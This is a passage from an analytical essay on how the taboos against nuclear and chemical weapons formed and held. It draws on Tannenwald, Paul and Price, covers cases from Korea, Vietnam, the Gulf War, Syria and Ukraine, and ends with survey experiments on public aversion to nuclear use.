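The other precedent was poison gas, which armies had used heavily in the First World War and largely held back in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested that public disapproval might make the bomb equally unusable. Some officials soon feared this too. As news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, played down the evidence. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former War Department aide, wrote that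 the plan had been to explode the bomb high enough to limit radioactive poisoning, so nobody could liken it to gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this, because officials gave radiation little thought before Hiroshima and chose the height mainly for the blast. Bundy's account is therefore better evidence that officials worried about the comparison with gas in 1946 than that they planned around it in 1945.

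President Truman's decisions helped set the bomb apart from other weapons. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, instead of the armed forces, and kept the decision to use them for the president alone. He later defended this by saying that the bomb killed women and children and was not a military weapon like a rifle or a cannon. Yet Truman also began an immense nuclear buildup and made the bomb central to American defense.

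The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" came from diplomacy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and of other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who drafted the wording, later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. The UN General Assembly repeated the wording in its first resolution, in January 1946. In August 1948 a UN commission adopted a definition covering atomic explosives, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

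This definition classifies existing weapons by type and only future ones by their effects. It therefore covers a small atomic shell but not the incendiary bombs that burned Tokyo. Anyone who later wanted to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary ones had to argue against a category that governments had already accepted and American officials had helped define.

### Four pathways to a prohibition

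A weapon can be put in a separate category without its use being forbidden. Tannenwald describes four ways the use of nuclear weapons became forbidden: pressure from society, attempts by rival powers to discredit each other's weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use, which eventually became an obligation.

Public pressure grew mainly from fear of fallout. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, a protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Church groups, scientists and housewives joined it, the physician Albert Schweitzer made radio appeals against testing, and some protesters sailed into the test zones. The campaign taught people to think of a nuclear weapon as a kind of poison as well as a very large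 explosive, the comparison officials had feared in 1946.

The campaign also changed policy. In August 1958 President Eisenhower told advisers who favored testing that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests that year and banned them in the atmosphere in 1963. It is hard to say how much of the pressure was moral, because the protesters were also worried about their own children, who were drinking milk contaminated by fallout. From the mid-1950s, polls found that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, although the survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* has since found that the public's aversion is weak.

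Power politics also helped the taboo form. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm appeal to ban the bomb, which Tannenwald says 500 million people signed. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and relied less on nuclear weapons, so a ban would have weakened it less than the United States. China's leaders took part hoping to make it harder for the Americans to use the bomb in Korea. American officials dismissed the appeal as propaganda, which it largely was, but it was effective because many people in the West and in developing countries already agreed with it. Both superpowers then felt obliged to attend disarmament talks for the sake of appearances. The talks kept the case against nuclear weapons in public view, so governments can evidently help spread a norm without believing in it.

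Individual leaders mattered because a few people controlled the weapons. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, said afterward that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed, even though NATO's official strategy depended on the threat of first use. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and introduced electronic locks against unauthorized launches. Tannenwald suspects that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible given how hard Eisenhower tried to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary ones. If so, the bomb's destructiveness did not make a taboo inevitable.

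The last pathway, repetition, resembles custom in international law, where long practice creates duties. The reasons for early non-use need not have been moral, since bombs were scarce, troops were not ready, and leaders were sometimes lucky. But each crisis that passed without a nuclear explosion made any later use look like a bigger break with the past. After the Korean War, a new group of Joint Chiefs worried about the precedent of non-use and asked for a clear decision on whether they could count on nuclear weapons. Repetition is the least specific part of Tannenwald's explanation, because on its own it could just as well produce a tradition as a taboo. As the record of restraint grew, breaking it would do more damage to a state's reputation even if nobody thought nuclear use was wrong.

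### American resistance

The United States, the most powerful state in the world, tried to stop the taboo from forming. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". That month John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the government had to find a way to remove the taboo. In December 1954 NATO agreed that it could answer a conventional Soviet attack with tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

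Dulles campaigned against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1957 he wrote that new designs could confine blast and radiation mostly to the target. The government also watched peace groups, withheld information about radiation, and spread pro-nuclear propaganda, some of which it knew was false.

The campaign failed. In 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was not ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local wars, though he still expected this to change. In 1958 Eisenhower estimated that up to two-thirds of world opinion and half of American opinion opposed the administration's course.

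American policy then moved toward the prohibition. The Kennedy administration invested more in conventional forces. In the late 1960s the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use, in a treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the 1970s it gave up plans to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes. Tannenwald quotes Schelling, who thought the decisive objection was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear detonations. In 1977 and 1978, protests led President Carter to shelve the neutron bomb, a small warhead that releases more radiation and less blast. The bomb was hardly more inhumane than existing warheads, but opponents feared it would make nuclear war look more acceptable.

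This history fits poorly with the realist view, common among scholars of international relations, that norms merely reflect the interests of the powerful. The taboo suited the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States opposed it for years and failed to stop it. The United States could accept the taboo, however, because it kept its arsenal and could afford conventional forces as well.

### Separating the taboo from self-interest

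Fear of retaliation can explain why the superpowers did not attack each other with nuclear weapons once both could strike back. Tannenwald therefore examines the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States fought enemies without nuclear weapons. Deterrence does not explain those enemies' behavior well, since China, North Vietnam and Iraq all attacked the forces of a nuclear power, as Argentina did when it fought Britain over the Falklands in 1982. They may have done so because they expected that power not to use its nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation of the overall pattern of non-use, but says it may not explain most of it.

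Her main rival is T. V. Paul, who regards non-use as a tradition. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the weapons' horrifying effects and concern for reputation and precedent lead nuclear powers to deter themselves. He accepts that a moral norm has become mixed with these calculations over time, but treats reputation as the main cause. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, adds that a real taboo would forbid people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He thinks governments could abandon the tradition if circumstances compelled them to.

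#### Korea, 1950–1953

In late November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before but could do little harm to the United States. On November 30 President Truman said at a press conference that the United States was actively considering using the bomb and that field commanders would make the decision. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, calls the statement untrue, but it so alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb.

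The Joint Chiefs had military reasons for holding back. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other officers disagreed about the targets. Tannenwald points out that people tended to find suitable targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. In March 1951, a research group told the American command that there were many large targets but almost no troops had trained for nuclear warfare. An exercise that autumn confirmed that it was hard to locate enemy formations in time.

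Tannenwald suggests that the lack of readiness resulted partly from Truman's reluctance, which had slowed planning since 1945. That may be right, but the argument is risky because almost any practical obstacle could count as a hidden effect of the taboo. A new and secret technology would have taken time to bring to the battlefield anyway.

Some in Truman's government objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, found them "offensive to all morality", though he wrote this only in a 1954 letter. Rusk recalled that Truman refused to use a nuclear weapon on a dam on the Yalu River, even though the air force's largest conventional bomb had barely scarred it and only a nuclear weapon could have destroyed it. Other officials worried more about appearances. One at the State Department warned that because the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar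 monster conceived by American cunning", using it would hurt the United States even if conventional bombs would have done the same damage. The government's restraint was conditional, though. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander, received authority to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and wanted to end the Korean War quickly. The US stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer a reason for restraint. The National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the Kaesong area as a target and agreed with Dulles that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed. They said this privately to their advisers, so they were not bluffing to scare an enemy. In May the council approved a contingency plan for the following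 year, in case the peace talks failed. It called for troops to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later.

Nobody can therefore know whether restraint would have held. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented the casual use of nuclear weapons and gave other developments time to happen. For Eisenhower and Dulles, though, the taboo was a political burden imposed by other people's feelings, which is close to Paul's account. Paul's explanation that officials feared setting a precedent has less support here, since Tannenwald finds little evidence that they worried about showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable.

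#### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its nuclear weapons, although suitable targets existed. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use them.

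Fear of a wider war played a larger role. Officials worried that nuclear strikes on North Vietnam could bring China into the war, and that they might then need more nuclear weapons to defeat its army. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk smaller than the civilians did, and in 1964 they argued that nuclear weapons would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese attack. Since the experts disagreed about the danger, it cannot fully explain the civilians' strong reluctance, but a cautious president might have held back for that reason alone.

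Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. In 1965 he described some unusual designs for nuclear weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, which would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected every design, and Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects and wherever it happened.

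This looks like a taboo, because the planners rejected the type of weapon even though it would have done no more harm than the alternatives. But a strategist who cared only about keeping a clear boundary would also have rejected Cohen's designs, since any nuclear explosion in war would blur that boundary. Cohen described the opposition as political, but he was an enthusiast for such weapons and was writing years later about people who had turned him down.

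Documents from the time show how reluctant American officials had become to consider using nuclear weapons. In September 1967 an aide listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last, which he marked as "virtually unthinkable", was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with low-yield nuclear weapons. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of a leak, which shows that officials were worried about their reputation, whatever else they felt. Rumors caused an outcry anyway. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that their use was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald finds this denial implausible, and McNamara himself gave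 a military reason as well as a moral one.

President Nixon is the clearest case of calculated restraint. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon at first kept the plan from his secretaries of state and defense, and he canceled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained from using nuclear weapons if he could have done so as secretly as he bombed Cambodia. If so, he would have failed the test of whether a leader follows the rule even when he could break it unseen. He held back because others, including members of his own bureaucracy, would have been appalled.

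Nixon's case fits Paul's account at least as well as it fits Tannenwald's. But the prospect of reputational damage stopped him only because many other people found nuclear use abhorrent.

#### The Gulf War, 1991

By the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, hardly anyone in the American leadership saw using nuclear weapons as a serious option. The United States and its allies had nearly a thousand nuclear weapons on ships in the region. A small one could have hit troops in the desert or destroyed underground bunkers. Military planners studied nuclear responses to a chemical or biological attack, but political leaders never debated them. When the secretary of defense asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled answering, "Let's not even think about nukes". When asked about tactical nuclear weapons, White House chief of staff John Sununu reportedly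 said "we just don't do things like that". In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately decided against a nuclear response even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

Sununu's remark is what one would expect from someone following the logic of appropriateness. Others still weighed the consequences. A senior army planner said that using such a weapon would lose the United States the moral high ground, and officials feared that even threatening to use one could break up the coalition against Iraq. By then, the main practical reason for restraint was concern about the long-term consequences of nuclear use, including the precedent it would set. Tannenwald admits that this concern had become hard to separate from the taboo.

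The simplest explanation for why the coalition did not use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War is that it could win without them. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because it had come to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that leaders who saw them as ordinary would have had no reason to rule them out in advance. This is a fair reply, but she also concedes that the coalition never faced a situation desperate enough that its leaders might have reconsidered. Although the war is good evidence that leaders no longer considered using nuclear weapons when they did not need them, it is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had been losing.

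### What the prohibition leaves in place

Even at its strongest, the taboo does not stop states from possessing nuclear weapons or preparing to use them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep theirs for the time being, on the understanding that they will pursue disarmament. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. States also continue to make nuclear threats. In January 1991, American officials hinted that they might use nuclear weapons against Iraq, although they had already decided not to.

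Paul takes the war plans as proof that there is no taboo. Tannenwald answers that prohibitions develop gradually, as people accept fewer exceptions, and that nuclear use has become unthinkable for almost every purpose except as a last resort. She wrote in her earlier article that American presidents have thought about nuclear weapons fairly independently of the military's plans. So officers could rehearse an attack that no president would seriously consider. But on this account the taboo is weaker than the word suggests, because thousands of people have to spend their careers preparing to use the weapons.

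Deterrence gives governments a reason to keep this arrangement. A nuclear threat works only if the enemy believes it, so a state that relies on one cannot look completely unwilling to carry it out. Paul also argues that non-use served the superpowers' interests, because it made their monopoly look more legitimate and helped discourage other countries from acquiring the bomb. They could give up using nuclear weapons against weaker enemies and still keep the power that came from owning them.

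A norm against using a weapon need not limit how many a state builds. Preczewski (2016), in *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, compared American decisions across the Cold War and found that norms constrained both use and possession, but inconsistently and not necessarily in the same way. No single theory of restraint, whether moral, reputational or military, explained all the decisions.

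Most of this evidence comes from the United States, a democracy whose leaders have to worry about voters. The Soviet Union also accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, but historians know much less about why. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear program, argues that the country's leaders felt moral as well as practical inhibitions in the wars of 1967 and 1973, but still considered the weapons usable as a last resort. Official promises not to use nuclear weapons first have proved easy to revise. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993, after its conventional forces had weakened. India made the promise in 1999, but in 2003 it added an exception for replies to chemical or biological attacks.

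Somebody may eventually break the taboo, since the weapons are ready and plans for using them exist. Tannenwald thinks it could survive a nuclear attack by terrorists or an outcast state, because other governments could condemn the attack as an aberration, especially if they did not respond with nuclear weapons. The taboo would be less likely to survive a deliberate attack by a major power. She considers it more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives many violations because they are usually hidden and most of society still upholds the rule. A nuclear attack would be public, and there are few states to uphold the rule. All of this is conjecture, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the taboo began to form.

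## How the taboo on chemical weapons survived violations

Nobody knows what a violation would do to the nuclear taboo, but governments have violated the taboo on chemical weapons many times. Both sides used poison gas heavily in the First World War, and Italy, Japan, Egypt, Iraq and Syria have used it since. Yet 193 states now belong to a treaty that forbids them even to own chemical weapons, and governments accused of using them deny it.

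The political scientist Richard Price asks why gas became a special case when its defenders could argue that it killed fewer people than high explosives. In *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, Mattox (2020) estimates that gas caused about 1.29 million casualties in the First World War. Roughly 93 percent survived, although about 12 percent were permanently disabled. In 1928 Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who wrote the US Army's official comparison of the war's casualties, called the low death rate striking. He also saw it as a military advantage, because each wounded soldier would need four or five others to look after him.

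Mattox replies that how humane a weapon is depends more on the needless suffering it causes than on how many people it kills. A British sergeant major who survived an early gas attack wrote that his comrades had "died like rats in a trap". But soldiers' reactions varied. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, points out that in the novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* gas is one misery among many, and the soldiers find tanks more horrible. The suffering gas caused therefore does not by itself explain why governments banned it but kept explosive shells.

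### A genealogy of the ban

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) looks for a better explanation using a method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how a moral rule came about, without assuming that its current purpose explains its origin. Accidents and struggles for power may have mattered as much as good reasons. The genealogist also studies how people talked about a practice, because talk can make some acts seem normal and others unthinkable.

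One source of the taboo on chemical weapons was a much older taboo on poison. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 hardly discussed their ban on poison in war because everyone already agreed. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues that the ban on chemical weapons builds on this older taboo, which links poison with treachery and invisibility. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggests that people inherit an aversion to toxic substances, an idea that *The Poison Weapons Taboo* connects with evolutionary biology. Price rejects this idea. An inherited aversion would not explain why many soldiers got used to gas during the war, or why some veterans later recommended it. More probably, the poison taboo gave opponents of gas a ready-made argument.

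The ban on gas itself began almost by accident. The 1899 delegates also agreed not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", which no army had yet. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price calls the ban "almost a throwaway", because the delegates wanted agreements to show for the conference and gave up nothing by making this one. People usually protest a new weapon after an army introduces it, then get used to it, but gas had a bad name before anyone used it. The United States refused to accept the ban, and one of its commissioners noticed that other delegates already tended to "attach odium" to the American position.

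The declaration applied only to wars between its signatories, who considered themselves the civilized nations. Price argues that this made gas harder for them to use against each other and easier to use against everyone else. In 1919 Winston Churchill wrote that he was strongly in favor of using gas against "uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be deadly.

### From The Hague to Geneva

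On April 22, 1915, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine at Ypres in Belgium. Germany argued that this was legal, because the gas came from cylinders and the declaration covered only projectiles. It also argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces. The German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us". Germany's enemies did imitate it, and by the end of the war the two sides had used 124,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018).

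The taboo on chemical weapons recovered from a large violation in 1915, partly because its opponents blundered. After the war, the chemical industry and the officers in charge of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. In a 1921 headline based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, the New York Times claimed that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. The campaign frightened people into wanting a ban. By 1926 the lobby was playing down the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed public opposition to gas on hysteria and propaganda. According to History News Network, American gas officers still expected people to accept gas eventually, as they had accepted bayonets, bullets and bombs.

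Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* describes how each new treaty drew authority from the one before it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and ban its use only against cities and civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. The delegates accepted the ban because they thought it repeated the Hague declaration and the Versailles peace treaty, and because it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

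Price and Tannenwald think the interwar bans would probably have failed without the Hague declaration. That is plausible but impossible to test. Gas had killed about 90,000 people, so governments might have tried to ban it anyway.

The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first or had not joined. In practice, the protocol was a promise among its members not to start a gas war, and a payoff-based model describes such an arrangement well.

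### Where fear of retaliation is enough

Many people expected the Second World War to be a gas war, but no army used gas on the battlefields of Europe. The payoff-based explanation is strong. Each side warned the other that it would retaliate with gas, and protective equipment made gas less useful against a prepared enemy than most new weapons. Moral scruples cannot explain Adolf Hitler's restraint, since his government murdered people with gas in concentration camps. Price accepts that fear of retaliation was what mainly held him back.

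Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with firebombs, since the risk of retaliation did not stop them from using firebombs. They also point out that neither side was ready for a gas war. President Franklin Roosevelt detested gas, so American officers found it hard to get money for it. In Germany, the legal ban was one reason gas production had low priority. Each side suspected that the other was better prepared. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, attributes the lack of preparation mainly to the culture of the armed forces. The stigma probably contributed to it as well, but the restraint in Europe can be explained without the stigma.

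The payoff-based model has more trouble explaining restraint in the Pacific. The American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" on islands where Japanese troops had dug in and many Americans were dying. Japan was using gas in China, so Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying the United States faced no threat of retaliation there, but Japan could not have done comparable damage to American cities. Restraint was still fragile, and Dolan cites General Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas as an example. Roosevelt had died that April, and Price wonders whether President Truman, who did not seem to share Roosevelt's dislike of gas, would have held back if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

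People later treated this restraint as a moral precedent, whatever the reasons for it. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's use of gas, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, but nobody present knew why.

Governments did use gas elsewhere. The Carnegie Council gives these figures for the main cases between the Geneva Protocol and 2018.

| Attacks | Years | Reported scale |
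|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia | 1935–36 | 15,000 casualties (Soviet estimate) |
| Japan in China | Second World War | At least 2,000 dead and 35,000 injured |
| Egypt in Yemen | 1963–67 | Repeated attacks, including with nerve gas |
| Iraq against Iran | 1983–88 | 60,000 soldiers needed treatment (Iranian figure) |
| Iraq against the Kurds of Halabja | 1988 | Up to 5,000 dead and 10,000 injured |
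| Syria against rebel areas | 2012–18 | At least 50 attacks, with over 1,000 dead in one |

Many of the victims had no protection. Mustard gas burns the skin, and Ethiopian soldiers and villagers often went barefoot. None of the victims could retaliate with chemical weapons, so fear of retaliation explains rather well whom governments chose to attack with gas.

It doesn't explain why the great powers spared so many other defenseless enemies from gas. France did not use it in Indochina or Algeria, and the United States used no lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam. Nobody has substantiated the claims that the Soviet Union used it in Afghanistan. Perhaps the great powers decided that gas had too little military value to be worth the trouble. Mattox notes that the wind can blow it back, protective equipment makes it less effective, and it is dangerous and complicated to handle.

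Price argues that armies normally keep improving a new weapon until they find a use for it, and that the stigma interrupted this process for gas. But during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on nerve agents such as VX, which is a thousand times as toxic through the skin as the older agent sarin. The stigma didn't stop this work, so it can't be the only reason gas was rarely used in war.

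The two explanations are also compatible. If gas offers a well-armed state only a small advantage, even a modest concern about reputation or morality will outweigh it. Decades of restraint in wars where gas offered little are therefore weak evidence that the taboo would hold if breaking it offered a large advantage.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The right to retaliate gave every government an excuse to keep gas, which could lead to its use, as it did in Iraq's war with Iran. From 1983 Iraqi forces used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and other governments said little. The United States was hostile to Iran, and Reagan administration officials publicly suggested that Iran might have been responsible for the gas attack on Halabja. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics, "You are living on a civilized continent", using the old distinction between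 civilized and uncivilized peoples as an excuse.

Around 1900 people had feared gas as a future weapon of the strong, but by then officials were calling it the "poor man's atomic bomb". Several Arab governments accepted the comparison and argued that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones. Their argument was about who could own which weapons, and they did not defend the use of gas. The great powers wanted to keep their own nuclear weapons and stop poorer states from acquiring a cheap substitute, so their self-interest supported the norm.

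Talks between the superpowers in the 1980s led to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members may not use or possess chemical weapons, even for retaliation. They must declare and destroy their stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do.

A ban on possession lets inspectors find a violation before anybody is hurt, and a government that has destroyed its stocks needs time to rebuild them. But many chemicals have peaceful uses. A state may keep chlorine for industry but may not use it as a weapon. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Inspectors therefore sometimes have to establish what a chemical was for, as well as whether it was there.

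### Syria

On August 21, 2013, Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, with sarin. President Barack Obama had warned that chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He threatened air strikes, then hesitated. Russia and the United States arranged for Syria to join the convention and hand over its declared stocks. That October, Price wrote that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, and governments that had not acted over 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons now responded.

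This was too optimistic. Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014, and in 2017 a sarin attack in Syria's Idlib province killed 83 people. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks and the Islamic State group for one. Russia rejected their findings and used its veto, often together with China, to protect Syria in the Security Council. The United States launched missiles at Syria after the 2017 attack. That week, Price wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that the earlier lack of response was a serious failure that had probably encouraged President Bashar al-Assad. He still saw no "stampede" of governments waiting to follow Syria's example.

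### Ukraine

The latest test of the taboo involves tear gas. The OPCW (2024) found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine said it had collected after an attack on its border guards near the village of Illinka on September 20, 2024. The OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in three more incidents from October 2024. In a third report, on an incident near Mariivka on February 28, 2025, inspectors found the gas in grenade shells, soil, plants and the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. None of these reports identified who had used the gas.

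In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published a Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for the Illinka attack. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards, but this does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. Thirty-five countries and the European Union welcomed the 79-page report, while Russia's envoy said it relied on a fabricated social media post. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such attacks, according to the news agency UNN (2026). Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and has asked the OPCW to send experts, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

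The purpose of tear gas matters as much as its toxicity. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that Russian drones drop tear gas munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where other weapons can kill them. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and said this was not chemical warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention has since banned tear gas as a method of warfare, but it remains a marginal case, and a government that uses it risks less than one that uses sarin. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous chemical. Russia says it no longer has a chemical arsenal.

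### What denial and condemnation prove

Price argues that a norm can remain valid when somebody breaks it, and that the violator's excuses and other states' reactions show whether it has. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as humane. Until the last year of its war with Iran, Iraq denied using gas. It then claimed a right to defend itself, while saying that it supported the general ban. Syria denied ever using gas. Iraq and Syria could also have argued that gas is humane, and this might have helped them. Neither did, which is good evidence that public standards had changed.

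When a government uses chemical weapons and denies it, the denial shows that it expects others to object. The denial is much weaker evidence about the government's own beliefs, because a government with no moral objection to gas would also deny using it if an admission might bring sanctions or air strikes.

Those who condemn the use of chemical weapons may not be sincere. The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that governments invoked the taboo to serve their own interests and made the Syrian crisis worse. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* argues that some citizens privately support using such weapons but hide it for fear of disapproval. Insincere condemnation can still restrain a government that worries about its reputation, but that restraint is closer to a tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

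Price's argument also risks becoming impossible to refute. If respect for the ban, denial and outrage all count as support for the norm, little could count against it. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) addresses this by naming signs of both erosion and strength: the nature of the violations, how third parties react, how closely practice matches belief, and how well institutions carry out the ban. On these measures, the worst signs would be a government defending gas as a normal weapon, armies training and equipping themselves to use it first, members leaving the convention, or repeated attacks that nobody condemned.

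Some evidence does point toward erosion. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that the strikes threatened after Ghouta never came and that prosecutions looked unlikely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes the ban as "eroding fast". Price concluded in 2019 that the norm had not eroded overall, but since then Russia, a great power, has been accused of using gas month after month. It has faced some consequences. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. That is a small penalty for a state at war. The public standard still looks strong, since no government argues against it, but it has done little to restrain governments that a veto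 protects from punishment.

### Breaking and repairing the ban

After each of the worst violations, governments eventually strengthened the rules. The First World War led to the Geneva Protocol, and Iraq's attacks gave new urgency to the convention. Price judges that the agreement after Ghouta removed far more of Syria's chemical weapons than air strikes would have. Assad's government kept some hidden, but after his fall in 2024, the new government began working with inspectors to destroy them. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. According to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation in November 2026.

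This repair took 13 years and a change of government. Still, most states kept complying after Iraq and Syria broke the rule, partly because gas gave neither country a lasting advantage over them. Under a grim trigger strategy, one breach would have ended cooperation for good. Even after the worst attacks, other governments could investigate, tighten the rules and destroy the weapons. If a single breach gave the violator permanent control over everyone else, nobody could repair the ban.

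## What experiments show about the strength of the nuclear taboo

Historians can study only the crises that happened, so they can't find out how much more useful the bomb would have had to be for Eisenhower or Nixon to use it. Survey researchers can at least ask ordinary people about an imaginary war and change one detail at a time, such as the number of soldiers a nuclear strike would save. People for whom nuclear use is taboo should refuse however much the strike would gain, while people who weigh the gains against the harms should switch to approving it at some point. In most of these experiments many people do switch, though a large share refuse at every level tested.

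### An imaginary war with Iran

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) about a strike on an al-Qaeda target, varying how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one. According to Herzog and colleagues, people preferred the nuclear strike when it was more effective, and those who opposed it mainly feared a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States. T. V. Paul has this kind of reason in mind when he calls non-use a tradition. It gives people no grounds to object to a nuclear strike that would set no precedent.

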